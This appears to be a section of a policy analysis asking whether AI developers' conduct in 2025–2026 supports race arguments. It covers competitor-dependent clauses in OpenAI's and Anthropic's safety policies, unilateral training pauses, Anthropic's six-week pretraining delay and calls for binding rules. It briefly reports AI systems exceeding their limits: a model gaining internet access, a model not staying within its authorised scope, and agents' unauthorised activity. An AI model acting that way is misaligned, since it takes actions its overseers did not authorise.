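Since 2025, AI companies have rewritten safety policies with rivals in mind, paused training, withheld models and asked governments for common rules. These actions are evidence about AI developers themselves, so using them doesn't require a comparison with arms races, patent races or student volunteers. Experiments with volunteers can't show what the leaders of an AI company do when a rival is a few weeks behind.

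Race arguments can support stronger or weaker predictions about how AI companies behave under competition. The strongest is that no developer will ever slow down unless its rivals do too, which a single unmatched pause would refute. A more cautious prediction is that developers will slow down only briefly, and will loosen any promise that could make them lose their position. The basic conclusion, that developers take more risk than they would jointly choose, is weaker still. It could hold even if a company paused for two weeks every summer, because the company could still run more risk over the year than all the companies together would like.

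### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

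Fortune (2025) reported criticism at the time of the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a careless rival. If race arguments are right, we would expect such a clause, because a company that fears falling behind will want the right to respond. A company that kept the clause's conditions would avoid a race to the bottom, because it would always remain more careful than the rival it was responding to. But OpenAI judges whether the risks have changed and whether an adjustment is safe, and outsiders can check only whether it announces one. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework containing the clause as the foundation of its approach to these risks.

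In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and gave a race argument as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

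The new policy replaces the pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
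| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover the situation that race arguments describe, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. It may be the usual case, since the median model to top Epoch AI's index stays there for about seven weeks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, still includes the appendix on competitors.

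Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research group GovAI, that the change is smaller than it looks because the old promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. In October 2024, Anthropic's second version widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added its own clause six months later. The main change in 2026 was that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless.

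Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the February change is evidence about the company's promises rather than its safeguards. Many outsiders still saw the change as a breach. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Competition was only one of the reasons for Anthropic's policy change. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and a RAND report's judgment that the highest standard of protection against theft was "currently not possible", a problem Anthropic would have even without rivals. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because that could trigger a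 pause.

The clearest sign that competition mattered is an executive's remark to Time, quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." But AI executives know the race argument well, and some helped to popularise it. When they cite it to explain a decision, they may be reporting the pressure they feel or choosing the most respectable excuse available. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence for the argument than conduct that outsiders can observe.

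There is also some evidence that competition can push companies toward safety. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such policies by early 2026. This copying also fits the race argument, because adopting a policy slows a company down very little. But it does show that companies watch each other's safety policies as well as their products.

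### Pauses that no rival matched

In the second half of 2026 two companies stopped some of their work without any agreement that others would stop.

| Company | What stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | A security incident in July |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Improving alignment and security |
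| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

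OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th and wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic described its own halts in a post of 31 August. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. OpenAI ended the September pause on 1 October, restarting training and internal use "11 days" after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

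Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement of that kind. On 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic didn't wait for the pause to end, but it had presumably prepared the launch long before, so the date doesn't show that it exploited the pause.

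These events refute the claim that nobody will slow down alone, but a purely self-interested company might have done much the same. After a security failure, each further day of training risks another incident, followed by lawsuits, lost customers and investigations. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In terms of the externality argument, a breach raises the firm's own expected losses. The firm then stops because its incentives have changed, which is how race arguments assume firms behave.

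The pauses are also consistent with sincere concern, and their lengths don't show whether a company acted from concern or self-interest. A self-interested company would stop until it had fixed the fault that embarrassed it, and a worried one might do the same. Staying paused after fixing the fault would be evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI restarted once it had repaired the weaknesses that its own tests found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

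Withholding a release is also a different kind of restraint from stopping development. Like filtering a public model, it reduces revenue but leaves the company's own researchers free to use the model. It may even help the company slightly in a race to build the first decisive system, since rivals learn less about what the model can do. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence against such a race. The September pause is better evidence, because OpenAI also stopped using its most capable models internally.

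All the pauses were short. OpenAI's two add up to 25 days, about half the time that a typical leading model stays on top. Gan's calibrated model gives one estimate of how much such a delay matters, though Gan fitted its contest to an assumed research share. Under its formula, falling six weeks behind two otherwise equal rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 31 percent. Labs in that model race hard enough to run a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, even though they too would lose little from a six-week delay. But in a strict winner-take-all contest between equal labs, a lab that lost six weeks would lose everything. The pauses suggest that the companies' leaders don't believe they are so close to the finish that a short delay would decide the race.

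### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain as a reaction to trouble. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei says the main reasons are the security of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and the quality of its alignment, and he denies that any incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

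According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security during the delay, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued and would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. He warned that the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its security by January.

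Williams and Freund had written earlier in the year that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. The company had by then dropped its promise to do so, and nothing in the February policy obviously required this delay. The promise was therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's conduct, which in this case was more cautious than the policy seemed to require.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer on the blog Tech Trenches, questions how much the delay means, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. The post accepts that the company moved something, since Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing the products that earn money, with new versions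 of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading.

The share price rose about 7 percent that morning, but this is weak evidence for the blog's claim that investors saw no harm in the delay. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. More importantly, buyers at the listing could already read about the delay in the prospectus, so the price reflected any loss they expected from it before Amodei's essay appeared.

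Self-interest can explain part of the delay. Better protection against theft keeps Anthropic's most valuable asset away from competitors, so the company has commercial reasons to do this safety work. A reputation for caution can also help with hiring. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If that is right, competition for staff makes companies safer, an effect that formal race models leave out. thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race to superintelligence, which may matter more than the spread of good practices.

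In October Amodei had claimed a larger sacrifice. He wrote on X that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the Tech Trenches blog. The four-month wait came when Anthropic thought it was several months ahead, and the six-week delay came when Amodei described the American companies as close together. This fits the 2013 model, which predicts that when rivals can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. Two cases are far too few to confirm the prediction, and one concerned a release while the other concerned training, but future cases could test it.

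### Appeals for rules that bind everyone

If developers would all prefer to slow down but fear doing so alone, we would expect them to ask for rules that bind everyone. Company leaders repeatedly asked for such rules in 2026.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. The remarks fit a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since players in both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether the company would still pause if it could secretly keep going.

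*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories are better placed than outside theorists to know about that pressure. However, OpenAI paused part of its training about a month later, so the pressure was not overwhelming.

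Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared on 12 September. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. In the two-firm models, firms sustain restraint by matching each other's precautions, but neither pledge limited the speed of development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

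The White House Accord followed on 29 September. The companies signed an agreement that doesn't limit their speed and that they can break without penalty, as a race argument would lead us to expect. But the text would have been the same if the companies had wanted stricter terms and the government had refused, and President Trump was openly sceptical of slowing down. The companies may also have been unable to agree on a speed limit themselves, because a joint slowdown by competitors could count as a cartel. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether one would be legal, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese edition of the UA.News article. So the lack of an enforceable agreement may have more to do with competition law than with distrust between the companies.

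By the end of November there were still no new laws, and the companies asked again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes how the top labs all spoke out within hours of each other. Amodei proposed that Congress require independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government could have the power to block training. In the meantime, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. They did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

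David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape its rules to suit themselves. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but small developers can't. Amodei answers that the rules should cover only companies whose models are among the most powerful or close to them, but he leaves regulators to draw the line. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked in October, which gave critics more material, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge, because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI rules is public and concerns an industry that most people distrust.

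Companies could also want a slowdown to save money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that each improvement requires exponentially more spending, so investors would see a clearer path to profit if the labs spent less on racing. This supports the race argument's claim that developers would prefer a joint slowdown, and explains why competition authorities might object to one. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips and would lose orders, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Both positions match the companies' financial interests, as the premise about payoffs would predict.

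These motives can coexist, but some evidence helps a little to tell them apart. A company that feared harsher laws would offer voluntary measures in their place. The Accord fits that motive, but Amodei's request that the government be able to stop his own company's training runs doesn't. The employees have less to gain from regulatory capture than the companies do, though many own shares. Axios reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, which would be an odd position for someone who mainly wanted to protect market share.

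### Gaps in the record

Only about half a dozen companies build the most capable models, and almost all the evidence of pauses concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Statistically, the five episodes are also closer to one event than to five independent ones, because most of them followed the security failures of a single summer and each company knew what the others had announced.

The public record is probably biased in both directions. Companies have reason to publicise a pause and keep quiet about a test they cut short. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews through press reports, which The Decoder mentions in its article on the Preparedness Framework. But Amodei did not publicly defend the Mythos delay until months afterwards, so companies may have delayed other releases without announcing it.

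Every developer in the record has rivals, so there is no evidence of how a company would behave without them. A monopolist might also cut tests short, out of impatience or overconfidence, and under the externality argument it would still take too much risk. The closest available substitute is to compare one company's behavior as its lead grows and shrinks, as with Anthropic's two delays.

Nobody has yet won the largest prize that race arguments mention, or been sure of winning it. A company that pauses for 11 days when it risks losing a few weeks' lead might not pause when its leaders think the next model will decide everything. Or it might become more careful, because the danger would be plainer and commercial reasons to hurry would matter less. Companies' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 doesn't show which is more likely.

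Evaluators inside the companies could fill some of these gaps if they can see plans as well as safeguards. A log of each training run's planned and actual start dates, with the reason for any change, would show how often companies slow down without announcing it, and whether they do so less when a rival is close. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI was a pilot that concerned security.
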